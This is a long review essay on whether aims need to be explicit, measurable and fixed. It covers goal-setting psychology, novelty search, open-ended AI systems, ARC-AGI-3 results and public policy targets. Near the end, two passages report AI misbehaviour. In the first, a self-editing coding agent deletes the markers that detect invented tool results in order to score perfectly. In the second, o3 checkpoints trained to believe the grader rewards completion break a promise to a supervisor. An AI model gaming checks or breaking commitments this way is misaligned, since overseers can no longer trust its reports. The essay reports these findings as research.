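*A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) combined studies from 1966 to 1984. *The effect of goal setting on group performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) combined studies of people working in groups.

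| Comparison | Number of results | d |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: hard goal or easy goal | 70 | 0.58 |
| Individuals: specific hard goal or a vague goal or none | 49 | 0.44 |
| The same comparison, laboratory studies only | 26 | 0.57 |
| The same comparison, field studies only | 23 | 0.35 |
| Groups: specific hard goal or vague goal | 23 | 0.80 |

Locke and Latham's own review in 2002 put the effect size (d) of specific, difficult goals between 0.42 and 0.80. If results follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.44 means that the average person with a specific, difficult goal does better than about 67% of people without one. Mento and colleagues translate a d of 0.44 into a rise in output of about 9%, assuming that one standard deviation equals a fifth of average output. They suggested that the effect of goals might deserve the status of a scientific law.

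Their estimate may be too high because it rests mainly on published research, and journals tend to favour studies that find an effect. Eight of the 49 studies were also correlational, and in those, good workers may simply have had clearer goals. But the 41 experiments alone gave a slightly larger figure, 0.49, so the correlational studies can't explain the result.

Measuring progress seems to matter too. In three studies, one of them about saving energy at home, everyone had a specific, hard goal, but only some people got feedback on their progress. Those who did performed much better (d = 0.87). This is some evidence for the "measurable" part of the claim, although only 170 people took part.

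It is much less clear that the main result supports the "explicit" reading, because "do your best" is also a goal. Volunteers told to do their best know that the town wants sandbags, and they can count the bags they fill. Their instruction is close to an objective function (fill as many bags as possible), while the other group has a target of 40. The experiment therefore compares two explicit, measurable aims. An agent that always maximised would already be filling bags as fast as it could, so it would gain nothing from the target and might even stop at 40 if given one.

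People in the comparison group may set their own targets. In a 1985 sports experiment by Robert Weinberg and colleagues, 83% of them did, and the two groups performed about equally well. Nearly everyone in the study therefore had a target, so the similar performance doesn't show that targets make no difference.

### How a target helps

*Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) explains the effect of goals mostly through motivation. A goal directs people's attention to what will help them reach it and away from everything else. People also adjust their effort to the goal's difficulty and persist until they reach it. In one study, researchers matched crews of American loggers and gave some a specific, challenging goal, with a meter for counting the trees they cut. Those crews immediately cut more trees than the others. They also came to work much more often, apparently because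 they enjoyed comparing their count with the goal.

A target can also prompt people to think about their methods. The Weyerhaeuser timber company set its truck drivers a high target for daily trips from the forest to the mill. The drivers started using their radios to coordinate, so that a truck would be waiting whenever logs were ready to load. Seijts and Latham point out that the drivers already knew how to use a radio. The target gave them a reason to apply that knowledge, which is easier than discovering a new method.

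### Tasks that people have to work out first

Robert Wood, Mento and Locke reported in a 1987 meta-analysis that specific, hard goals help much less on complex tasks than on simple ones. Kleingeld and colleagues expected the same pattern in groups, but found that task complexity made no difference to how much such goals helped.

A specific target makes people do worse on some unfamiliar tasks. Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989), in *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, asked students to predict the share prices of 100 companies from three clues about each. Some students had to come within $10 of the actual price, and others only had to do their best. Another version gave some students a limit of $20 or $30, or one that tightened from $30 to $10 during the task. Across three experiments with 152 students in all, the specific, difficult goals made students search more among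 possible strategies and predict less accurately. A likely reason is that people who change their method after every miss never learn how well any one method works.

In 1989, Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found that beginners in an air traffic control simulation did worse when given a specific high target than beginners told to do their best. Kanfer and Ackerman argued that beginners need all of their limited attention to learn the task, and that watching the score uses some of it up.

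Latham and his colleagues then gave beginners a different kind of specific goal, called a learning goal, which was to discover a certain number of ways to do the task. Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, gave 114 business students a simple or a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with a target for results did better than those told to do their best. On the complex task they did worse, and students with a learning goal did better than both groups. *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001) reports the same order of results as on the complex task for 96 people who had to work out how to schedule classes.

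In *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*, Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004) used a more realistic test. They asked 170 business students to run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. Every company began with 7% of the market. In each round, students made decisions in ten areas, such as prices, advertising and alliances with other firms, and they could buy information about the industry. After the eighth year, the government deregulated the market, and strategies that had worked became less effective.

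All the students read that market share was the most important measure of success. One group then had to do its best to get as much market share as possible. A second group had to reach at least 21%, and a third had to find and use at least six strategies for increasing market share.

| Goal | Students | Average share, year 2 | Year 8 | Year 13 | Students who reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
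| Do your best | 59 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6 |
| Reach 21% | 61 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 1 |
| Find six strategies | 50 | 7.7% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 8 |

Only one student whose goal was a 21% share reached it, compared with eight of those looking for strategies. The strategy group also spent longer on the game, felt more committed to their goal and were more confident of succeeding. Seijts and Latham later wrote that this group's market share was almost twice that of the students with the 21% target. It was about 1.7 times as high in the last year, and about 1.5 times as high on average over the three years in the table.

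However, telling those students to find six strategies may have hinted at how the game worked. Before deregulation, five strategies increased market share, and the more of them a student used, the more her share grew. A student who tried six strategies because she was told to would probably have done well even if she learned nothing from them. A town can't get a similar hint about its river, because nobody knows how many good ideas there are to find.

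The learning goal was as explicit and countable as the market-share target, but it measured something other than what the students ultimately wanted. The experiment is therefore evidence against aiming directly at the final score while you are still learning, but it provides little evidence about whether vague aims work. There was no statistically significant difference in performance between the group with the vaguest instruction and the group with the 21% target.

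Students' attitudes mattered more when their instructions were vague. Among students told to do their best, those who said they liked learning new things tended to do better, and those who said they liked proving their ability to others tended to do worse. Among students given a 21% target, these attitudes made no significant difference. An organisation that gives its staff a vague goal may therefore depend more on whom it hires.

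Utman (1997), in *Performance Effects of Motivational State*, combined studies of a looser kind of learning goal. Experimenters encouraged some people to master a task and others to demonstrate their ability, but gave neither group a number to reach. The people trying to master the task performed better.

### Specific goals in teams

The advantage of specific learning goals seems to disappear when people have to work together. In *Goal setting in teams*, Nahrgang, DeRue and colleagues (2013) put 320 students into teams of four to guard an area in a military simulation. The teams had to tell friendly forces from enemies and stop the enemies quickly, using vehicles that were either fast or powerful but rarely both. Some teams had specific learning goals, some had the general goal of learning as much as they could, and some had a specific performance target.

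The teams with specific learning goals did worst, especially when the task was more complex, because they coordinated less. Nahrgang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a list of things to learn would make people concentrate on the list, share less of what they noticed and help each other less. The experiment didn't include teams that were simply doing their best to score well, so it can't show whether a performance target worked better than having no target.

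In *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance* (van Mierlo and Kleingeld, 2010), groups built towers with individual goals, a group goal, both, or only a vague goal. The groups with individual goals cooperated little and built poorly, while those with the vague goal unexpectedly cooperated and built well. Van Mierlo and Kleingeld suggest that when people have little time and must be both fast and accurate, a difficult quantity target encourages them to take risks that keep them from reaching it.

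The meta-analysis of groups supports the same conclusion. Groups did far worse when members had goals for their own individual performance (d = −1.75), and better when members had goals for how much each would contribute to the group's result (d = 1.20). These averages come from only six and four results, respectively, and the second is very uncertain. But the pattern is what we would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, since a teammate who is busy with her own score has less time to help others.

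### Learning more by dropping the goal

Suppose the town is training two people to operate the sluice gates on its river. It tells Ben to get the water down to two metres, and he adjusts the gates until he succeeds. It tells Carla to experiment and see what each gate does. Ben reaches two metres first. But if the town later needs the water at three metres, Carla may do better, because she knows how the gates work and Ben knows only one combination that produced two metres.

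The Australian psychologist John Sweller found this kind of effect in the 1980s. In geometry, for instance, a teacher can ask pupils to find one particular angle or as many angles as they can. Pupils who want one angle usually work backwards from it, looking for a step that closes the gap between where they are and where they want to be. Sweller argued that this takes up so much memory that they have little left for noticing the general rules. Pupils finding as many angles as they can don't have to keep a distant goal in mind.

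Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak gave a different explanation. They think people with a specific goal search for actions that reach it, while people without one test ideas about how a system works. In their experiments, people learned to control a complex simulated system. Those with a specific goal could solve the first problem, but when the goal changed they did worse than people whom the experimenters had encouraged to explore freely and systematically.

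This is relevant to the "fixed" reading of the claim. An agent that will only ever have one goal may need to know only the quickest route to it, but an agent whose goal may change, as Ana's did, has more reason to learn things that don't help with its present goal.

*Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* replicated an experiment by Burns and Vollmeyer and found that people solved problems more accurately after learning with a non-specific goal, whether they had operated the system or only watched. But exploring helps only if people discover something. In Pretz and Zimmerman's *When the goal gets in the way*, people predicted which way a balance would tip when weights hung at different distances from its centre. Some of those with a non-specific goal discovered the rule. Among people who never discovered it, those with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on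 the difficult problems.

*Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of this research, reports that specific goals helped people learn in some experiments and non-specific goals helped in others. One proposed explanation is that the effect depends on whether the goal suits what is to be learned. If Ben's goal is to keep the water at exactly two metres, he may learn very little if he can do it with one gate, but a great deal if he has to understand all of them.

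### Vague and open goals in sport

*The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2022), a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 1,764 participants, found that specific goals (d = 0.37) and non-specific goals (d = 0.72) both helped, with no significant difference between them. The average effect across all kinds of goals was 0.47, but results varied so much that the effect in a new study of the same type could fall anywhere from −0.26 to 1.19.

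The reviewers counted process goals as non-specific, and these had by far the largest effect, so including them may account for the higher figure for non-specific goals.

| Type of goal | Example for a darts player | d |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Keep the elbow still | 1.36 |
| Performance | Score 60 with three darts | 0.44 |
| Outcome | Beat the other player | 0.09 |

"Keep the elbow still" is a precise instruction, though it doesn't mention a score. The specific category also included goals about winning, which had almost no effect and lowered that category's average. The comparison is therefore partly between attending to technique and attending to results. The reviewers also couldn't account for the goals' difficulty, which is half of Locke's theory, and most participants were beginners. Only three of the studies reported checking beforehand whether they had enough participants to detect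 an effect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two kinds of goal work equally well.

Two of the studies, by Barry Zimmerman and Anastasia Kitsantas, had by far the largest effects in the review. In one, some novice darts players had an explicit goal throughout but changed it partway, concentrating on their technique until the throwing movement had become automatic and then on their score. They ended up more confident, more interested in darts and more satisfied than players who concentrated only on technique or only on score.

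An open goal is looser than any of these because it has no set level or end point, as when a runner decides to see how fast she can go. Researchers became interested in open goals after athletes described having them during flow, a state of complete absorption. According to the 2022 review, experiments with mental tasks and walking have found that open goals can improve performance and make people feel more confident or think better of how they did. At the time of the review, nobody had run an experiment on open goals in sport. Even a successful trial would be better evidence about doing without a target than about doing without a measure, because "see how fast you can run" is still about speed.

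### Founders who stated what they expected

In nearly all these experiments, including those with sandbags, schedules and share prices, somebody knew how to score the results before the task began, and the experimenter varied only what she told people about the scoring. The founder of a new company is in a position more like the town's, because she doesn't know whether her idea is any good, what her customers will want or what kind of business she will be running in two years.

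Arnaldo Camuffo, Alessandro Cordova, Alfonso Gambardella and Chiara Spina ran a randomised trial with 116 Italian startups, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. The researchers taught half of them to do this as a scientist would, by setting out a theory of why the idea should work, deriving hypotheses from it and testing them rigorously. The others relied on their intuition about how to assess their ideas. The researchers then tracked the companies for about a year.

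A founder who wants to sell breakfast to commuters might write down a prediction that at least 30 of 100 people at the station will pay in advance for a week of breakfasts, and decide to rethink the idea if fewer do. A founder who relies on intuition might talk to the same 100 people, remember the enthusiastic ones and carry on.

The founders with the scientific training performed better and were more likely than the others to switch to a different idea, but they were no more likely to give up altogether in the early stages. A larger study by Camuffo and colleagues, published in 2024, covered 759 firms in four trials. In that study, the training made founders more likely to abandon their ideas. It also seemed to make them change direction a few times, rather than never or repeatedly.

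These trials are the best experimental evidence that being explicit helps under real uncertainty, but the founders were explicit about their beliefs and how to test them. Nobody gave them a target for the company, and both groups presumably had the same loose aim of building a business that worked. The founders who wrote down exact predictions were more willing to change what they were trying to build. A council could similarly state what it expects a levee to do in the next three floods, and what would make it reconsider, without agreeing on a formula for the good of the town.

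The training also taught founders to think about causes, choose whom to interview and avoid leading questions, and any of these might have helped even without a written hypothesis. The first trial lasted only about a year, so a founder who spent it on something that would take a decade to succeed would have looked like a failure.

### Mistaking the measure for the aim

Someone who adopts a measure can forget that it only stands in for something else, a mistake accounting researchers call surrogation. Suppose a restaurant chain wants loyal customers and tracks loyalty with a survey. A manager who begs diners for a ten out of ten, knowing it will annoy them, is gaming the measure. If she surrogates, she sincerely believes that a rise in the survey score is a rise in loyalty. She may still care about loyalty but be wrong about whether she is getting it, unlike someone whose values have been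 captured in Nguyen's sense.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied this in experiments where people played managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found that people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several, presumably because having several makes it harder to believe that any one of them is the strategy itself. In a second paper (2013), they found that people surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy, perhaps because they remembered what the measures were for.

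Both remedies keep measurement, which suggests that the danger lies less in having an explicit measure than in having only one and getting it from somebody else. The experiments were short, though, so participants had little time to forget their original purpose, whereas the walkers Nguyen describes took years to forget theirs.

### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman published *Goals Gone Wild*, which argued that business schools and managers prescribe goals too freely. Specific, hard goals can make people neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take foolish risks, cheat, learn less and lose interest in the work. In one of their examples, the American retailer Sears set its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour in the early 1990s, and staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. The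 researchers compared goals to a strong prescription drug and proposed a warning label.

In 2004 Ordóñez, Schweitzer and Bambi Douma asked people to make words from sets of letters and then report their own scores. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than people told to do their best, and those who had only just missed it were the most likely to do so.

Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and misreporting research, and pointed to the hundreds of studies in which goals had improved performance. They also said the theory's supporters had long known about the pitfalls and written about how to avoid them.

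They were right about that last point, because four years earlier Latham had written with Seijts that high targets for results sometimes lead people to misrepresent whether they have met them. Their example was the telecommunications company Lucent, whose chief executive prided himself on setting his managers "audacious" goals. A former employee alleged in a legal complaint that the company's unreachable goals had caused staff to mislead the public. So both sides accepted that targets can cause harm, but they disagreed about how often this happens and whether to blame the target or the manager who set it.

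Neither the cases of Sears and Lucent nor the hundreds of favourable studies can settle that. We don't know what staff at the two companies would have done without the targets, and most of the studies measured what the goal was about. When a field study reported several objective results, Mento and colleagues chose the one that best matched the goal or the individual's performance. That choice makes sense for testing whether goals motivate people, but it means a worker who met her target by neglecting everything else could count as a success.

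A few studies have examined how goals affect parts of the work they don't cover. As early as 1978, Janet Bavelas and Eric Lee reported that people with higher goals produced more at the expense of quality. An experimenter who counts only bags would recommend a target of 40 an hour even if the town's volunteers met it by leaving half the bags loosely tied.

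## Experiments with search and learning algorithms that have no set objective

An experimenter who asks a volunteer to do his best can't stop him from privately setting a target, such as filling 40 bags. Search algorithms don't set private targets, so a researcher can run the same program many times, change only the formula used to choose which attempts to keep, and attribute any large difference in the results to the formula.

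### Scores that lead into dead ends

Much of this research uses evolutionary algorithms, which start with random candidate solutions, score them, discard the low scorers and copy the rest with small random changes. The score usually measures how close each candidate is to a goal.

Deception occurs when such a score leads the search towards dead ends. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, and you have to push them together to get out, so a score based on the distance between your fingers would reward the wrong move. A council could make the same mistake if it always adopted the change that most reduced the next year's flood damage. It might raise the levee a little every year and never start moving houses uphill, because a half-finished move costs a lot and protects few people.

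Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate results that lead to a solution "stepping stones". They argue that deception gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because people know less about which stepping stones lead there. Their alternative is novelty search, which they first described in 2008. It ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The score for a behaviour x is its sparseness, the average distance to the k most similar behaviours on record:

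ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the most similar behaviour, μ₂ the next most similar, and so on. Whoever runs the search chooses k and the measure of distance. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance between two robots' finishing points. If k is 3 and the nearest earlier finishing points are 1, 2 and 2 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops in a corner where many others have stopped scores close to zero.

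The search repeats these steps:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it finishes.
2. Calculate its sparseness, using the current robots and an archive of past ones.
3. Add it to the archive if its sparseness is above a set threshold.
4. Breed new robots from the highest scorers.
5. Stop if a robot has reached the exit.

### Robots in a maze

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves the small neural networks steering the robots and gradually adds parts to those networks. They ran it with identical settings under three conditions. One rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the exit, one rewarded novelty, and one gave robots random scores. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it.

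| Test | Distance to the exit | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze: successful runs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Easier maze: average attempts needed | 56,334 | 18,274 | – |
| Hard maze: successful runs | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with outer walls opened: successful runs | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the exit worked no better than choosing at random. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, did far better than either, so wandering alone can't explain its success. Once robots had stopped in every dead end, later ones could score well only by going somewhere else, and eventually the exit was one of the few places left.

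Novelty search rarely worked once Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. It succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, a difference too small to show that novelty search was better. Robots could now head off into the empty space outside, where every stopping place was new but none helped them learn about the maze. Novelty search therefore depends on surroundings that limit how many different things a robot can do.

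They also tested a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots rewarded for distance. The best walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. Early robots all fall over, and rewarding distance favours those that fall furthest forwards. A robot that has started swinging its legs back and forth is closer to walking but may fall sooner. Novelty search keeps it because it falls in a new way.

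### Whether novelty search does without a metric

Novelty search still has an explicit objective function, sparseness. Its results show that a metric unrelated to the goal can sometimes work better than one that measures distance from it, but not that a search can do without a metric. The formula for sparseness stays fixed, although the behaviours that score well change as the archive grows.

Novelty search also requires someone to decide which differences between robots count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it finished, a sensible choice if you already know that the task is to get somewhere. When they described robots only by their distance from the exit, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in different parts of the maze as alike. The precision of the description mattered much less. The search still worked when they recorded 200 positions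 along each robot's route, and when they divided the maze into only 16 squares, although the 16-square version took about three times as long.

The experiment also still had a goal. Under all three conditions, each robot had sensors that showed the direction of the exit. The program also checked whether each robot had reached it. Without that check, the search could have continued after a robot reached the exit.

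Straight-line distance may simply have been a bad score. Someone with a map could have scored the robots by the length of the route still to go, and the dead ends would not have trapped the search. Lehman and Stanley answer that nobody has such a map for an ambitious problem. That is a good reason to distrust a score that estimates progress on an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't apply to problems that people already know how to break into steps.

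### Pictures that nobody set out to find

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures. A small network produced each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a shade of grey. The site showed a user 15 pictures. She picked the ones she liked, and the site made 15 more by randomly altering the networks that produced them. She could publish a picture for others to develop further. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull after 74 generations. Earlier pictures in that line looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

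In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with the same algorithm, but replaced the users with a formula that rewarded pictures for matching the target. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that recovered it, out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
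|---|---|---|---|
| A simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

A full run involved about 4.5 million pictures, while the 74 generations that led to the skull contained only about 1,100. Even the successful runs produced more complex networks than the original. The networks that recovered the crescent used about 20 functions on average, compared with 7 in the original.

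The matching formula seems to have been reasonable. When Woolley and Stanley gave the algorithm the right network structure for the simple pattern, so that it only had to adjust five numbers, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They blame deception rather than the formula. The eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so any search that rewards resemblance will discard them, and measuring resemblance more accurately would discard them faster.

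### What the lost skull can show

The skull may be like a hand of 13 cards dealt from a shuffled pack. You are certain to get some hand, but you will almost certainly not get the same one again, whether or not you are aiming for it. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after somebody had found it, and didn't test how often people would find it again without a target. They say that evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a human.

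They suggest judging Picbreeder by how reliably it produces interesting pictures of any kind, and it did well by that standard. But this changes what counts as success. The standard suits a Picbreeder user, who can be pleased with a car or a butterfly, but not a town that needs to keep its houses dry and can't accept an interesting bridge instead.

Besides adding a target, the experiment removed the judgement of Picbreeder's users, who noticed symmetry, recognised the beginnings of a face and remembered what had looked promising. Some arrived with a particular picture in mind, though Woolley and Stanley report that they often found the site frustrating. The others had a loose goal, such as finding a picture worth keeping, and used a great deal of judgement in pursuing it. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that a vague aim can guide a search if whoever holds it can recognise a promising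 result, but weaker evidence that a search needs no aim at all.

An explicit target doesn't always make such pictures unreachable. In a later experiment, described in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley trained a network to reproduce the Picbreeder skull, a target that another search method had failed to reach. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's connections in whatever direction reduces the error. The network drew the skull almost perfectly.

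But the two networks were very different inside. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while similar changes in the trained network mostly smeared the picture. This supports Woolley and Stanley's complaint about clumsy networks. The difference matters if somebody later wants a different skull because, as with Ben and Carla at the sluice gates, aiming straight for one result can leave less to build on when the goal changes. Kumar and colleagues looked at only a few pictures, so the pattern may not hold for networks in general.

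### Combining novelty with an objective

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution, then an ordinary objective to refine that solution. They describe a 2009 study in which Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment and also tested rewarding novelty and progress together. Novelty alone reached the exit fastest, but the combination produced more exact solutions. Another option is to search for novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum standard, which might have kept the robots inside the opened maze.

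Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm (2015) sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each. A council that used it would keep its best levee, its best wall and its best plan for moving houses, even if the ten highest-scoring plans were all levees. The same year, Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot thousands of ways of walking. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried a few of these and found one that worked in under two minutes. The explicit aim throughout was to walk fast. The variety was useful because the designers couldn't predict which way of walking would be fastest after the damage.

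### Language models as judges and as inventors

Language models can now make each step of a search more productive by suggesting changes that are much better than random ones. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, models rewrite a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites keeps a varied set of good ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Users have to supply code that can score any candidate, which the developers name as the system's main limitation.

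Other researchers have used language models to replace the judgement of Picbreeder's users. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune had a language model pick new tasks that were interesting as well as learnable. This addresses the problem with the opened maze, where robots could keep finding new places to stop that interested no one. The aim is vague, and the model applies it case by case, using what it has learned from human writing. But if the model judges interest poorly, the search has no independent check on its choices.

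The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, combines open-ended search with a measured score. It starts with one AI coding agent that edits its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of every version that still works. It is more likely to build on versions with high scores and few descendants, but it can choose any version in the archive. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, the agents' score rose from 20% to 50%. They improved much less when each version could build only on the latest one. The archive therefore helped, as stepping stones did in the maze, but the researchers still used a score to measure improvement. In a separate test, they asked agents to stop inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect invented results, a kind of failure that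 theorems on proxy measures predict.

AlphaEvolve and OMNI worked on different problems, so their results don't show which approach discovers more. Systems with a reliable check do have the more striking record. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the organisers of a competition for AI systems think the year showed that AI could exhaustively work through open problems once somebody had formalised them. One of their examples is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge produced with the AI model Claude. A check on a finished proof doesn't measure how close a partial proof is, so whoever is looking for the proof needs some other guide on the way, as the robots did in the maze. The organisers are now preparing a test of what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas.

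### Games that don't explain how to win

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that tests whether an agent can work out an aim for itself. At each turn the agent sees a grid of coloured squares and chooses from at most seven actions. It gets no instructions and, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is "never told the objective".

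That is true only of each game's own objective. The foundation's prompt told every model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The game's code defines what counts as winning, and a level ends when the player wins. The first level is easy enough that a player can win it by luck and so learn what to aim for. The designers therefore set an explicit, measurable and fixed objective, which the agent has to discover.

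The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two completed. It scores agents by how few actions they take. If a strong human player finishes a level in 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the agent gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%.

Before the full release of ARC-AGI-3, simple exploration did surprisingly well. The winner of a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% by learning to predict which actions would change the screen and trying those. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing and systematically explored a map of the game's states. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, far more than the best language models of the time. Like novelty search, these methods could make progress without guessing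 the goal. They also took many actions, which lowers the score.

Language models have since improved greatly. The scores below are for games that the foundation keeps private. The provider adapter setup lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
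| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The gap between the two setups suggests that the low scores partly reflected poor memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in an earlier model, which did much better once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% in an agent system NVIDIA had built. A model that forgets what it has tried will do badly even if it is good at working out a game's goal.

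These results show that an agent can do very well without being given a specific target at the start, but not that it can do without one later. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its hypotheses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then writes down which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. This resembles what the Italian founders learned to do with their business ideas. But each game has one correct winning condition, and the player knows she has met it when a new level appears. Ana gets no such signal when she picks the right career, and neither does the town when it builds the right flood defence.

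### Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader supplying the reward. Even if the reward hypothesis is true, an agent trained on a reward may not want the reward itself. It might only pick up habits that score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version, the copy that believed the grader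 rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared on some other tasks, though its strength varied. So an explicit score that developers use only for training can become something the agent aims at, even when they don't want it to. The experiment can't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

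## Records of governments and organisations that adopted numerical targets

People who work under a public target also learn what their evaluators reward. The stakes are much higher than in an experiment with sandbags or share prices, because a hospital manager may lose her job for missing a waiting-list target, and a central bank's decisions affect millions of people's wages. But governments and organisations don't assign these targets at random, so their effects are harder to isolate.

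### Why a public body might state its aim

Once a government states its aim as a number, outsiders can inspect and argue about it. Many countries compare medical treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. Researchers rate other states of health by asking people about gambles, much as we did to find the council's utilities.

Suppose a drug costs $30,000 and gives a patient four more years, each rated 0.75. That is 3 QALYs at $10,000 each. Some people may think 0.5 would be a fairer rating. But if the health service pays up to $20,000 per QALY, it should buy the drug at any rating of 0.375 or more, so it doesn't need to settle the dispute.

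A published rating also gives people something specific to object to. Sighted people often dread blindness and give a year of it a low rating, which implies that a year of a blind person's life is worth less than a year of a sighted person's. An official who made that judgement without stating it would be harder to challenge. Officials can't avoid such judgements by leaving out the numbers. If a council refuses to spend $1 million on strengthening a school when the work would have saved two children's lives on average, it has in effect valued each life at less than $500,000.

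A stated aim can also change what other people do. Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2% this year and agree their wages accordingly. If the central bank then lets prices rise by 5%, labour becomes cheaper than anyone planned and firms hire more people. A bank that cares about jobs will be tempted to do this. Here is an invented formula for its losses, where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected:

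(π − 2)² − 6(π − πᵉ)

| People expect | The bank delivers | The bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | −9 |
| 5% | 2% | 18 |
| 5% | 5% | 9 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the bank does better by delivering 5%. People can work this out, so they expect 5%, and the bank ends up with a loss of 9 and no extra jobs. If it could have bound itself to 2%, its loss would have been 0. Economists call this the dynamic consistency problem.

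The bank in this example already has an objective function and minimises its losses perfectly. Its problem is that other people can predict what it will do. A published target may help because everyone can see when the bank misses it, provided the bank faces some consequence for missing it. This argument supports a fixed aim as well as an explicit one, but it applies only to agents whose success depends on what others expect of them, so it gives Ana no reason to announce a target for her career.

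### How a central bank uses a target

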